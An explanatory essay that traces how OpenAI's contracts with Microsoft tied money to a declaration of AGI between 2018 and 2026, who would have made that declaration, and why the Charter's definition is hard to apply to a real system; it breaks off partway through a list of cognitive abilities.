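# Who should decide that a company has reached AGI, and whether its board should have the decisive say

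## AGI, OpenAI's structure and the question of who declares

In a June 2023 page about its legal structure, which Gizmodo later quoted and dated, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote, "The board determines when we've attained AGI." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do with their minds. The board had six members and belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Its finding would have cost Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, money, because the agreements under which Microsoft used and sold OpenAI's technology excluded any system the board judged to be AGI.

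The sentence drew wider attention in November 2023, when an OpenAI employee quoted from the page on X and VentureBeat asked several outsiders about it. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, and Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, both thought it unusual for a board to rule on something so specific. Casey saw no legal obstacle, since a company may reserve particular decisions for its directors, and directors are expected under corporate law to oversee whatever is critical to the company's mission. Three of OpenAI's six directors at the time ran the company: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The others were Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

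Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, would not take up the question. She told VentureBeat that arguing over the board's size or diversity lends credit to the claim that AGI is possible. That is a fair complaint about publicity, but it has less force against a contract. Once two companies have tied money to the term "AGI", someone has to decide when it applies, even if the concept is doubtful.

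### The definition

OpenAI had defined AGI five years earlier, in April 2018, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition appears in its Charter, a short statement of principles, and The Next Web quoted it on 10 April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison checked archived copies of the Charter page and found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019.

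The definition requires a system to work largely on its own and to outperform people, not just match them, at most work of economic value. OpenAI did not specify in the Charter how to measure this or who should do so.

OpenAI has also used a looser definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work. A model could easily meet one definition and not the other. For example, it might beat nearly everyone at examinations but be unable to do an office job for a month without supervision. A board with both definitions could defend either calling that model AGI or declining to. Below, AGI has the Charter's meaning unless another is named.

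### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners to pay profits to. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than it believed it could raise in donations. It therefore created a company under the nonprofit's control, OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019).

A profit cap limits the total an investor can get back. OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would bring in orders of magnitude more than it owed its investors and staff. On that assumption, the cap would have sent most of the wealth from AGI to the nonprofit.

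The cap settled who would get the money, but OpenAI relied on other rules for decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's example was a decision about payouts, but on a plain reading the rule would also have covered a declaration of AGI, because it would have taken technology away from an investor.

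This arrangement survived the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and his return. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, links that upheaval to friction between the nonprofit and for-profit sides. The following April, Fortune (2024) still described the decision on AGI as the nonprofit board's, though by then the board included a former US Treasury secretary.

OpenAI ended its capped-profit structure on 28 October 2025. It had explained that May that the cap suited a time when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, and that it now wanted ordinary shares. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company has shareholders and makes profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose.

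According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group when the deal closed, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, which Microsoft (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

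Those percentages have probably shrunk since, because selling new shares leaves existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reports a later funding round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports about $11 billion more in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation's control, however, rests on special voting rights rather than its percentage. These rights let it appoint every director of the Group and replace any of them at any time.

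The Foundation's board now has eleven members, and only Altman and D'Angelo remain from the six-member board of 2023. Most of the eleven also sit on the Group's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote, was the only exception when OpenAI announced the new structure. OpenAI promised that a second director would move to the same position within a year.

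### What a director owes, and to whom

The overlap matters because the two boards have different legal duties. Directors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to use their position for someone else's benefit rather than their own. Directors of an ordinary company owe that duty to the corporation and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. OpenAI states in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

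Suppose that keeping a new system off the market would cost investors several billion dollars and make the public somewhat safer. A director of an ordinary company would have to justify the loss as good for the business in the long run. A director of the charity would have to decide whether selling the system serves the mission, and the investors' loss alone would not be a reason to sell. A director of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh the investors' loss against the gain in safety, and would usually have wide discretion in doing so.

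A group of critics had objected to this difference before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* said the old structure carried a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In a follow-up on the revised plan of May 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests, and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, to insist on such a duty. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts how a group of former employees made a related argument to a federal judge, urging the court to take the original nonprofit's constraints seriously. OpenAI answers that the Group has the same mission as the Foundation and that the Foundation can remove the Group's directors. Taylor adds that the company made several changes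 after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general.

It therefore matters which board would vote on a declaration of AGI. The Foundation's eleven directors could disregard Microsoft's losses, but the Group's board, made up of nearly the same people, might have to consider them. Microsoft's October 2025 announcement does not specify which board would decide, referring only to a declaration by "OpenAI".

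### What Microsoft stood to lose

In 2023, Microsoft's intellectual property licence allowed it to use OpenAI's models and the methods behind them, but only for technology short of AGI. A declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would therefore have set the point at which that permission stopped.

Under a revenue share, one company pays another a set percentage of its sales, whether or not it makes a profit. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from April 2026. Under the October 2025 terms, the payments were to continue until a panel of outside experts had verified AGI.

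The terms that made Microsoft's rights depend on AGI became known as the AGI clause. Casey expected it to cause trouble. When a nonprofit owns all of a business, he told VentureBeat, no minority shareholder can object to what it does, but Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the mission of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. He thought managers would have to put profit first by default, and he doubted that Microsoft would have agreed to anything else. OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft had done so, accepting a request "to leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". The contract was not public, so in 2023 outsiders could not tell how far the two companies shared this understanding.

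### Four questions in one

To ask who should decide that a company has reached AGI is to ask at least four things:

1. What counts as AGI?
2. Who finds that a system has reached it?
3. Who can check the finding?
4. What follows from it?

OpenAI's 2023 page defined AGI, gave the board the power to decide when it had been reached, and stated what would follow. The sentence about the board did not mention anyone who could overrule it. Until the October 2025 terms added the expert panel, Microsoft would have had only the remedies its contract and the courts allowed.

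Who should decide that a company has reached AGI depends on how AGI is defined and what the decision triggers. If a test could measure AGI, the best decider would be whoever runs tests well. But the Charter's definition calls for a judgement about most of the economy, so technical skill matters less and whom the decider answers to matters more. The need for a check also grows with the stakes. A claim in a press release can go unaudited, but when a finding moves billions of dollars from one company to another, both have a reason to skew it. Some insiders want outside scrutiny too. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, asks the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and its rivals by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

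The board's contractual power to declare AGI appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this wording as the end of the AGI clause.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman, no longer a member of the board, told reporters that he believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler takes this as proof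 that AGI has become a marketing term. At the least, Brockman's statement changed nobody's rights and was not a declaration in the sense that mattered in 2023, a formal decision with consequences under a contract or charter.

Even people who apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter disagree about whether AGI has been reached. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra rejected the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, already met that definition. She did so in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

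OpenAI had also concluded that Astra crossed the "critical" threshold for cyberattack in the company's safety policy, and this conclusion did have consequences. The Next Web (2026) reports that both released versions block the model's most advanced cyberattack abilities. A capability threshold is a stated level of one specific ability at which set safeguards apply, so it is much narrower than AGI. Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and here the developer made that decision about its own product. Someone would also have to make the same kind of decision under a law that attaches duties to a level of capability.

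OpenAI now wants thresholds of this kind for the whole industry. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company proposes that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each successive level. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the most promising basis for the levels, alongside other evaluations. Even with a numerical threshold, someone has to choose the level, run the test and report the result honestly. Someone also has to judge whether people can still monitor the models, which is OpenAI's own criterion for passing the first threshold and which perplexity does not measure.

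## What a declaration of AGI would have triggered, from 2018 to 2026

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences, which the companies changed more than once. In 2023, a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology, but by the end of 2025, Microsoft would have kept most of its rights. OpenAI's earliest commitment tied to AGI did not involve Microsoft.

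### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stretch of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The promise is part of the Charter's "long-term safety" principle. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) mentions that principle and lists the Charter as a trial exhibit dated 9 April 2018. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be, for example, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

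The trigger was therefore a forecast about another developer's work. Suppose OpenAI's researchers gave a rival a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, while the rival's own staff put it at 30 per cent. The rival's staff would know more, because they could see their unreleased models, but they might also have reasons to give a biased estimate. OpenAI did not specify in the Charter whose estimate would count or who would decide whether the rival was value-aligned. A management team that did not want to stop competing could always find grounds to doubt the rival's alignment.

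The job would presumably have fallen to the nonprofit's board, since the board controlled the company. The founders had given the board a similar role in their early plans. In November 2015, according to The Verge's list of exhibits, Altman told Elon Musk, his co-founder, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But nobody outside OpenAI had a contractual right to invoke the promise to assist. A rival that OpenAI declined to help could have done little more than complain in public.

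The promise was also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later business. After OpenAI sold Microsoft exclusive rights to some of its work, helping a competitor might have meant handing over technology that Microsoft had paid for. But the promise was still in the Charter in April 2026, when the two companies announced the terms that appear to have ended the AGI clause.

### The 2019 contract

OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment on 22 July 2019 and said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

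The 36-page contract behind that announcement stayed private until May 2026, when it became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury found that month that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

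That is almost the Charter's definition, except that the contract has "a system" where the Charter has "systems". If OpenAI had built one model that beat people at programming, another that beat them at legal and financial work, and a third that could run a warehouse, the three together might have outperformed people at most economically valuable work. The board could then have called them AGI under the Charter. Microsoft could have argued, with some basis, that no single system met the contract's definition, though a court might have treated the two wordings as equivalent because one so plainly comes from the other.

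The Verge quotes only the contract's definition of AGI. The clearest public statement about who decided came four years later, when OpenAI wrote on its website that the board determined when the company had attained AGI. GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporter went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, also reports that under the terms before October 2025, a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

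The standard the board had to meet would have mattered as much as the definition. If the contract made the board's good-faith judgement final, Microsoft would have had to show that the directors did not believe what they had declared. If the system had to meet the definition in fact, Microsoft could have brought economists and engineers to court to argue that it did not, and could have won even if the directors were honestly mistaken. Neither OpenAI's public description of the board's power nor The Verge's report shows which standard applied.

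Microsoft had few other ways to object. It had no seat on the board. An OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had put in, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent, so it had an effective veto over these decisions. But GeekWire's list of them does not include a declaration of AGI. Microsoft also could not easily have argued that the directors owed it a duty as an investor. Under the terms that OpenAI drafted for investors in August 2018, the nonprofit directors' fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", and Microsoft became a limited partner.

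Willison reprints a fable about this arrangement that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote in 2023. OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, and the nonprofit's board sends the investors a cheque for their full capped return, then cuts ties with them. The investors wail but have no legal recourse. The public terms were less generous than the fable, since nothing OpenAI had published required it to pay Microsoft anything before the licence stopped.

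### How Microsoft's exposure grew

At first, Microsoft had little to lose from a declaration of AGI. The judge in Musk's case set out the history of the deals in a January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Under a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement signed in July 2019, Microsoft was to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and be OpenAI's only cloud provider. In return, it got an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for one year.

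In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early language model. Altman told Musk in a text message that October that Microsoft had a copy to use in its own products and that OpenAI could still sell access to the model. If the board had declared AGI then, Microsoft would have lost its claim on OpenAI's later technology, but it had not yet built much on GPT-3. Microsoft's executives also expected to earn their money elsewhere. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had written in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from selling it cloud computing.

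The companies amended the collaboration agreement in March 2021 and January 2023, each time widening Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. By the 2023 deal, ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application yet released, and Microsoft was preparing to rely on OpenAI's models across its own business. The exclusion of AGI had barely changed, but it now covered the successors to products that earned substantial revenue.

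Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost after a declaration. Willison describes its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void", which suggests that it would have lost everything, including the models it was already selling. GeekWire mentions only future models. OpenAI's own description supports GeekWire's version, because it describes a licence that covered pre-AGI technology but not an AGI system. On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 but would have had no right to the system that the board had declared to be AGI, or to anything more advanced. Because a model can fall behind within a year, the older licence would soon have lost most of its value.

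### Sufficient AGI and the $100 billion test

In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that the 2023 agreement contained a financial test, called "sufficient AGI". In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, those profits were about $100 billion.

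OpenAI would have had to show that its systems could earn $100 billion in profit, but it would not have had to earn the money first. Headlines usually reduced this to a rule that AGI means $100 billion in profit. Showing that the systems could earn that much would have required a forecast of prices, costs and competition over many years, and the result would have depended at least as much on the market as on the systems' abilities. Even an extraordinary system might never be able to make $100 billion if three rivals were selling similar ones at close to cost, while a mediocre system might make that much with a large advertising business and enough users.

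The reported $100 billion figure does make sense as a term in an investment contract, though, and court documents show where it probably came from. According to the order on FindLaw, Microsoft could take out up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment, a total of $92 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, which came out at the trial, in which Microsoft was aiming for the same return. If the reported $100 billion is right, Microsoft's share made up more than nine-tenths of it, and the other early investors had about $8 billion between them. In effect, OpenAI would have reached sufficient AGI once its technology could earn enough for it to pay Microsoft everything it owed.

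The threshold may also have been set to rise over time. Microsoft's $60 billion limit was due to increase by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. If those increases compounded, the limit would have reached $72 billion in the first month and about $179 billion by January 2030, and Microsoft's total entitlement would have risen from $92 billion to about $211 billion. The Information describes the threshold as whatever investors are entitled to, and gives $100 billion only as the total at the time. The reporting does not establish whether the contract defined the threshold in the same way or fixed it in dollars. If it was tied to investors' entitlements, the longer OpenAI took, the more profit its systems would have had to be capable of making. If it was fixed, the test would have become easier to meet as the economy and the AI market grew.

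Wired reported in 2025 that the 2023 terms contained both tests. The board alone could decide that OpenAI had built AGI as its Charter defines it, but a finding of sufficient AGI needed Microsoft's agreement. This is hard to reconcile with The Information's report that AGI would be achieved "only" when the profit test was met. If "only" is accurate, the board's own finding would have had no effect on the contract until OpenAI's systems could also earn the required profits.

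How much power the nonprofit had depends heavily on which report is right. OpenAI told the public in 2023 that its board decided, without mentioning a profit test or Microsoft's agreement. Wired's account is consistent with that statement. If The Information's account is right, the statement left out the most important condition. Both reports imply that Microsoft had some protection against an early declaration by 2023, but nothing that has come out about the 2019 contract shows any such protection.

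Wired reported that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The companies indirectly confirmed this when they removed the restriction in October 2025, announcing that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties." Until then, the restriction made a declaration more dangerous for Microsoft, which would have lost access to OpenAI's most advanced systems when it had no replacement and had not been free to build one.

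### October 2025: a declaration that needs verifying

OpenAI could not become a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's consent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights under the 2019 agreement covered the conversion, although it had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. A financing round led by SoftBank also depended on OpenAI converting by the end of 2025. The companies signed an outline agreement on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to settle the terms. The terms under negotiation included the AGI clause.

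Microsoft and OpenAI announced together on 28 October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' text leaves the declaration itself to OpenAI, although several press accounts say the panel would make it, including GeekWire's and *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, in the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter Sources. The panel could therefore have stopped a declaration that it thought premature, but it had no stated power to act if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

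The more important change was in what a verified declaration would do. Before October 2025, Microsoft stood to lose the AGI system itself. Under the new terms, its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so it could keep using and selling that system for years.

Microsoft still had three things to lose:

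- **Exclusivity.** Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host access to OpenAI's models for outside developers, lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".
- **Research rights.** Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
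- **The revenue share.** OpenAI's payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would make them over a longer period than before.

GeekWire wrote that Microsoft's intellectual property rights "run through 2032 regardless", which is correct for models and products but not for research. The companies defined research rights narrowly, to cover development methods and models meant only for internal use or research. The definition excludes a model's architecture (its design), its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the code for running and adjusting it, all of which Microsoft kept. If Microsoft had lost its research rights, it would still have had the finished models and everything needed to run them, but it could no longer have seen how OpenAI was making the next ones.

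If the panel had verified AGI in June 2027, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, and competitors such as Amazon could have negotiated for the same models. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's research methods three and a half years earlier than it otherwise would have. Its claim to a share of further revenue would have ended, apart from any payments still outstanding. It would have kept its shares in OpenAI and could have continued selling the AGI system through 2032.

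The research rights would have ended in 2030 even if the panel had never verified AGI, but the companies gave no end date for the revenue share. The revenue share was therefore Microsoft's largest open-ended stake in the panel's decision. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025. If the 20 per cent share applied to all of that revenue, it was worth about $4 billion a year, and OpenAI was growing quickly.

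Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI had been declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", presumably ceilings on the computing power used to train them. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have constrained Microsoft much in 2025, but they could have within a few years if training runs kept growing.

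The terms described in the announcement end at different times. The compute thresholds apply until someone declares AGI, the revenue share and research rights last until the panel verifies it, and exclusivity lasts simply "until" AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had taken until December to agree, Microsoft would have been free of the compute thresholds for nine months while still entitled to its revenue share. It is unclear from the announcement whether Microsoft would also have kept exclusivity during that time, but the announcement is only a summary, and the contract may well be more precise.

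### 2026: the trigger disappears

The terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that they had changed neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. They did not repeat the definition. The Verge's report in May gives the 2019 wording, and the companies have not said whether the October 2025 agreement used the same words or kept the profit test. The test would at least have needed rewriting, because the restructuring had abolished the capped returns it was based on.

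Two months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. Under the new terms, which Willison quotes, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

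Compared with the October terms, the new terms leave very little that a declaration of AGI would change. Microsoft has already given up its exclusivity, so AGI cannot end it. The revenue share has a maximum and a fixed end date in 2030, whether or not OpenAI builds AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products had already stopped depending on AGI the previous October.

The companies did not announce that the AGI clause had been dropped. Willison concluded that it had been, "as far as I can tell". The Verge agreed, and Heath wrote in Sources that Microsoft would now get its cut even if OpenAI declared AGI before 2030. In May, The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* stated as fact that the new agreement omitted the clause. A later column, The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, also refers to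 the clause in the past tense and calls its test "neither concrete nor easily observable".

These five accounts agree, but they should not count as separate confirmations, since they were probably all based on the same announcement. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. His remark is better evidence because, as OpenAI's president, he was in a position to know the contract.

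A declaration of AGI may still affect Microsoft's research rights. In the terms that Willison quotes, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" describes only OpenAI's payments, and the licence through 2032 is for models and products. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. If the companies kept this provision, Microsoft could still lose a few years of access after a verified declaration. Brockman's statement suggests that they changed or removed it, but a remark to reporters is weaker evidence than the text of a contract.

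The table sets out the versions in order. The entries for 2019 and 2023 rely partly on later descriptions and press reports.

| Version | Meaning of AGI | Who decided | Who could object | What a declaration would have cost Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, April 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI, presumably through its board, which would also have judged whether a rival was "close" | Nobody outside OpenAI had a contractual right to | Nothing, as Microsoft was not yet an investor |
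| Contract, July 2019 | The same, but for "a system" | OpenAI's board, by later accounts | Microsoft, in court | Rights to the AGI system and later ones |
| Amended contract, 2023 | The Charter's definition, plus "sufficient AGI": the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board; reportedly with Microsoft's agreement for sufficient AGI | Microsoft, by withholding that agreement or in court | The same rights, now over a much larger business, with no freedom to build AGI itself |
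| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | A contractual definition that the companies did not state | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel | The panel, by refusing to verify | Exclusivity, the revenue share, and research rights if before the end of 2030; model and product rights safe through 2032 |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant to payments or to the model and product licence | Apparently nobody | Apparently nobody needs to | Apparently nothing, with some doubt about research rights |

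## Whether the definition of AGI can be applied to a real system

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Anyone deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI would have had to work out what each part of that definition required and whether a real system met it.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rated the phrase on five criteria: whether it yields a test that competent people would score alike, demands breadth, is explicit about autonomy, names a group to compare the system with, and keeps a stable meaning over time. It got "partial", the middle of three marks, on all five. These are one researcher's ratings, and nobody had repeated them independently when the preprint appeared. But the gaps are easy to find by examining each part of the phrase.

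### Four phrases to settle

Autonomy comes in degrees. Suppose a system prepares a company's monthly accounts in six hours and an accountant then spends ten minutes checking them. The system has done nearly all the work, but whether it counts as autonomous depends on why the accountant is there. If the system makes mistakes that only an accountant would catch, it cannot do the job alone. If the law requires a qualified person's signature, the system may be able to do the whole job but lack permission. Whoever decides would have to choose whether autonomy means being able to work alone or being allowed to, and then say how many hours or days of unsupervised work make a system "highly" autonomous. Aguilera Briones marks the Charter down for leaving its position on autonomy unstated, which seems unfair, since the Charter uses the word "autonomous" but doesn't specify the degree.

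"Outperform humans" leaves open which humans. The median adult, the well-educated adult and the specialist set very different standards, and a system that answers tax questions better than almost anyone may still do worse than a tax lawyer. Since the Charter's definition is about work, the natural comparison is with the people who do that work for a living. Whoever decides would still have to settle what counts as performing better. A translation system might cost a hundredth of a translator's fee and make five times as many serious errors. A publisher of holiday brochures might say that it outperforms the translator, but a maker of surgical equipment would disagree. Some researchers have surveyed experts about machines that do every task both better and more cheaply than workers, but OpenAI did not mention cost in the Charter.

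"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of all tasks, occupations, hours or wages. Some forecasters set a much higher threshold, requiring that a system be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025, even if no employer has switched to using it.

The base year in that version matters because work that machines take over gets cheaper, and people move into work that machines have not taken over. If software did all bookkeeping at a hundredth of today's price, bookkeeping would almost vanish from the economy's total, and the software's share of "economically valuable work" would shrink as a result. If that share were measured against each year's wages instead of the base year's, a system could keep improving and never reach half.

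The last phrase raises the question of whether physical work counts. The Charter does not exclude plumbing, nursing or cooking, and older ideas of machine intelligence often included physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's prediction in 1970 of machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It also describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, which begins with a machine entering a stranger's home. Unpaid work is also hard to account for. Looking after one's own children has great economic value but earns no wage, so anyone who measured value by wages would leave it out.

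Journalists change these terms, apparently without noticing. Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's old definition as a system that does "all" economically valuable work "as well as or better than" people. The first change makes the scope much harder to satisfy, and the second makes the comparison easier. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* omits "highly", and The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* replaces economically "valuable" work with "viable" work. These are small slips in a news story, but any of them could change the result if it appeared in a contract.

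### One system, several verdicts

An example with invented figures shows how much the answer depends on the counting rule. In an economy of 100 tasks, a system outperforms people at 60, all of them desk work, which together account for 45 per cent of all wages. It needs a supervisor for some of these tasks, and the ones it can do alone account for 30 per cent of all wages. Physical work accounts for 30 per cent of wages and all other work for 70 per cent.

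| What the decider counts | Calculation | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 of 100 | 60% | Yes |
| Wages, all work | 45 of 100 | 45% | No |
| Wages, without physical work | 45 of 70 | 64% | Yes |
| Wages, without physical work, unsupervised success only | 30 of 70 | 43% | No |
| Wages, all work, unsupervised success only | 30 of 100 | 30% | No |

Every row describes the same system, and every figure is exact. More testing would not settle whether the system is AGI, because two decision-makers could agree on everything it can do and still reach opposite verdicts.

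But some of these rules follow the Charter more closely than others. The words "highly autonomous" are a good reason to count only unsupervised success, and nothing in the wording justifies excluding physical work. On the plainest reading, the last row is closest to the text, and this system falls well short. A board that wanted to declare AGI could reply that OpenAI makes software, that nobody there in 2018 had trades like plumbing in mind, and that a ten-minute check by an accountant hardly counts as supervision. These are reasonable arguments, and a board that accepted them would get 64 per cent. The wording therefore constrains a decider somewhat, because it makes some verdicts easier to defend than others.

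Real data would be harder to work with than the example, partly because jobs do not divide neatly into tasks. If a system can do nine-tenths of a nurse's tasks, but the remaining tenth is the reason a nurse has to be in the room, the system does less than nine-tenths of what the hospital pays a nurse to do.

### What the rival definitions measure

One response is to use a better definition, but the available ones measure different things, so choosing one largely decides in advance whether a system counts as AGI. The profit test reportedly added to the Microsoft contract in 2023, for instance, measured what a system could earn.

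In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI, which rates systems on the breadth of their abilities and on how well they perform. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises its six levels of performance, which run from no AI to a superhuman level at which a system outperforms everyone. "Virtuoso", one step below the top, means performing at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue counts as a virtuoso at one narrow task, but no system had reached that level across a general range of tasks.

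The scheme specifies which humans to compare a system with, but a contract that used it would still have to name a level. According to Aguilera Briones, DeepMind placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and used "Competent AGI" for what most people had previously meant by AGI, which no public system had reached. If a contract had said only "AGI" and relied on these labels, the parties could have disagreed in 2023 about whether the trigger had already been met or was years away. DeepMind has since moved towards measuring abilities separately. Its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match, and says that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for policymakers to govern well.

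Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer the most exact alternative. To count as AGI in their sense, an AI must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the quality of its thinking, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built up from a century of test results. There are ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent:

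- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

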